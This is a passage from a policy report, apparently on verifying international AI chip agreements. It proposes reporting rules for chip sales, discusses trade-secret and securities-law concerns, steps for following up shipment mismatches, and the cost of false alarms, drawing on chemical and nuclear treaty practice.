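Suppose one company in 100 cheats, and every cheater's records contain a mismatch. If 70% of honest companies also have mismatches, as in the chemical declarations, finding a mismatch at a company raises the chance that it is cheating from 1% to only 1.4%. If 5% of honest companies have them, the chance rises to 17%. Better reporting rules would therefore help inspectors by reducing honest companies' mismatches, even if the rules didn't catch any cheaters directly.

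### Reporting rules for chip sales

Four rules would address the largest errors in the comparisons of published accounts.

| Rule | What companies would report | Error it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Units by product | Processors, HBM stacks and accelerators, by model | Uncertain HBM prices, worth about 9% of the four designers' use |
| Named counterparties | The buyer, the seller and, if known, the final owner | Broadcom's other customers, a possible 19% error in Google's CoWoS use |
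| Common cut-off dates | Monthly shipments, with goods in transit listed separately | The 9.5% error from comparing TSMC's and NVIDIA's third quarters |
| Audited stock counts | Processors, memory, and working and failed packages | Uncertainty about unfinished goods, from 12% fewer to 22% more units |

The agreement would first have to specify whether companies count packages or processors. Every model would also need a standard code that the foundry, packaging plant, designer and customer all used.

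Stock counts would be the least unusual requirement, because auditors already attend them at companies with large inventories. These counts would also have to cover the number of chips, not just their value, and take place at all the companies on the same date. The counts should include failed packages, to test claims about scrap.

A reporting threshold would spare small businesses some paperwork but could create a loophole. If companies had to report only sales of 1,000 accelerators or more to one customer, a designer could sell 999 to each of 50 customers and leave almost 50,000 unreported. The threshold should apply to a company's total sales instead. The chemical declarations have a related problem because some countries apply the treaty's threshold to each trading company rather than to the national total, so several small exports can go undeclared.

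Both companies would also have to be required to report and to answer questions. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers 24 of the IAEA's methods and suggests an AI version of its itemized inventories. Companies would list the chips, memory and other hardware in each data center and file the list confidentially with an international body. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve at present, because no international body has the power to demand the lists. Voluntary reports could start sooner, but nuclear-weapon states, which can choose what they report, have left gaps in theirs.

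### Trade secrets and securities law

Companies would have good reasons to resist. TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with each other, and a list of its orders would reveal which of them was preparing a large product launch. During the chip shortage of 2021, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies for information about their inventories and largest customers. TSMC responded but withheld data about specific customers.

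Confidential reporting partly answers this objection, because competitors would not see the reports. Inspectors could match most sales by quantity and serial number without seeing prices, and ask for an invoice only when the two records differed. The OPCW gives each discrepancy its own key, so states can discuss it without revealing classified details in their messages. Inspectors could use the same system for chip sales.

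The remaining risk is a leak. A database of every accelerator's buyer would be valuable to foreign spies as well as competitors, especially if some buyers were armed forces. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between transparency and security as the central political problem for some AI agreements. Separate national databases would limit the damage from one leak, but they would recreate the problem that makes international nuclear transfers harder to match than domestic ones. As a compromise, national authorities could keep the full records and send the international body only the model, quantity, date and a coded name for each company.

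Regulation FD, a US securities rule, bars listed companies from giving important unpublished information to selected investors or analysts. It should not prevent a report to an inspectorate, because it is aimed at people likely to trade on the information and makes an exception for recipients who agree to keep it confidential. Inspectors would still learn about NVIDIA's sales before its shareholders did, so the agreement would have to prohibit inspectors from trading in chip companies' shares or passing on what they knew.

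Companies could also worry that they would have to disclose an inquiry to investors. They are less likely to have to if inspectors routinely ask about every mismatch above the threshold, because an inquiry would not imply an accusation. Investors would, however, have a strong claim to know about a formal finding that a company had hidden chips.

### Following up a mismatch

The OPCW's procedure begins with letters to both states. Each state can send a corrected figure, identify a year-end shipment, or report that it has checked its records and found nothing wrong. If both states give the last answer, the mismatch remains. A chip agreement would need further steps for these cases, and it would make sense to start with the steps that reveal the least private information.

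Suppose a foundry reports delivering 1.1 million processors to a designer, which declares 1 million accelerators. Each accelerator contains one processor and eight HBM stacks.

| Step | What inspectors learn | Processors still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck scope and dates | 45,000 were awaiting packaging on the cut-off date, and 15,000 went into products outside the agreement | 40,000 |
| Make a second, independent comparison | The designer used 8.24 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.03 million packages | 40,000, of which about 30,000 seem to have received memory |
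| Ask both companies | The foundry confirms its deliveries; the designer reports 30,000 failed packages and 10,000 processors in storage | 40,000, until someone confirms the designer's answer |
| Request invoices and unit counts | The packaging plant's records show 21,000 failures, and warehouse records show 10,000 stored processors | 9,000 |
| Inspect | Inspectors count the failed packages and stored processors, and look for 9,000 working accelerators | Depends on the count |

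The HBM comparison makes the designer's answer easier to test in this example, though it doesn't reduce the gap. It shows that about 30,000 of the missing processors were packaged with memory, so the designer could not plausibly claim that all 40,000 were in storage. The comparison is useful only if its figures come from separate records.

Inspectors should question both companies separately and at the same time, so that neither can adjust its answer to fit the other's. They should also set a deadline. Gilligan and colleagues warn against leaving nuclear mismatches open for "months, years, or even decades", because old ones are harder to resolve. A delay would also give a dishonest company time to move the chips.

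A letter asking about 200,000 missing accelerators would warn the company before anyone had secured the evidence. Inspectors could instead get delivery records from the foundry and memory makers first, or go straight to an inspection if they had other reasons for suspicion. But a right to inspect may go unused if invoking it amounts to an accusation. The chemical weapons treaty lets a member demand an inspection of another member at short notice, but nobody requested one in 2024, when the OPCW was following up 567 discrepancies.

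### The cost of false alarms

Inspecting every mismatch would quickly overwhelm an inspectorate. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, and an extra one for each of the 567 discrepancies would have nearly quadrupled that number. In 2017 it saved at least €400,000 in travel costs and 130 weeks of inspectors' time by combining inspections into 58 joint trips. At that rate, the overhead alone for 567 additional trips would be about €3.9 million and almost 1,300 weeks of inspectors' time.

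Incorrect declarations waste inspections even when there is no mismatch between records. Three of the OPCW's inspections in 2024 and nine in 2017 were at sites that turned out not to qualify for inspection, and the agency attributes the three in 2024 to declaration errors. A false alarm at a chip factory could do more harm, because inspectors might interrupt production or see a competitor's unreleased design. Repeated false alarms would also make governments less willing to act on a real one.

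The number of alarms depends on the reporting rules. If 200 pairs of companies reported every quarter, inspectors would make 800 comparisons a year. If discrepancies were as common as in the chemical declarations, about 560 of those comparisons would have one. If the rate were only 5%, 40 would. With well-measured errors and an alarm at two standard errors, as in nuclear accounting, honest companies would set off about 18 false alarms a year. A small team could question both companies in all 18 cases and inspect only the few that the companies' records didn't resolve.
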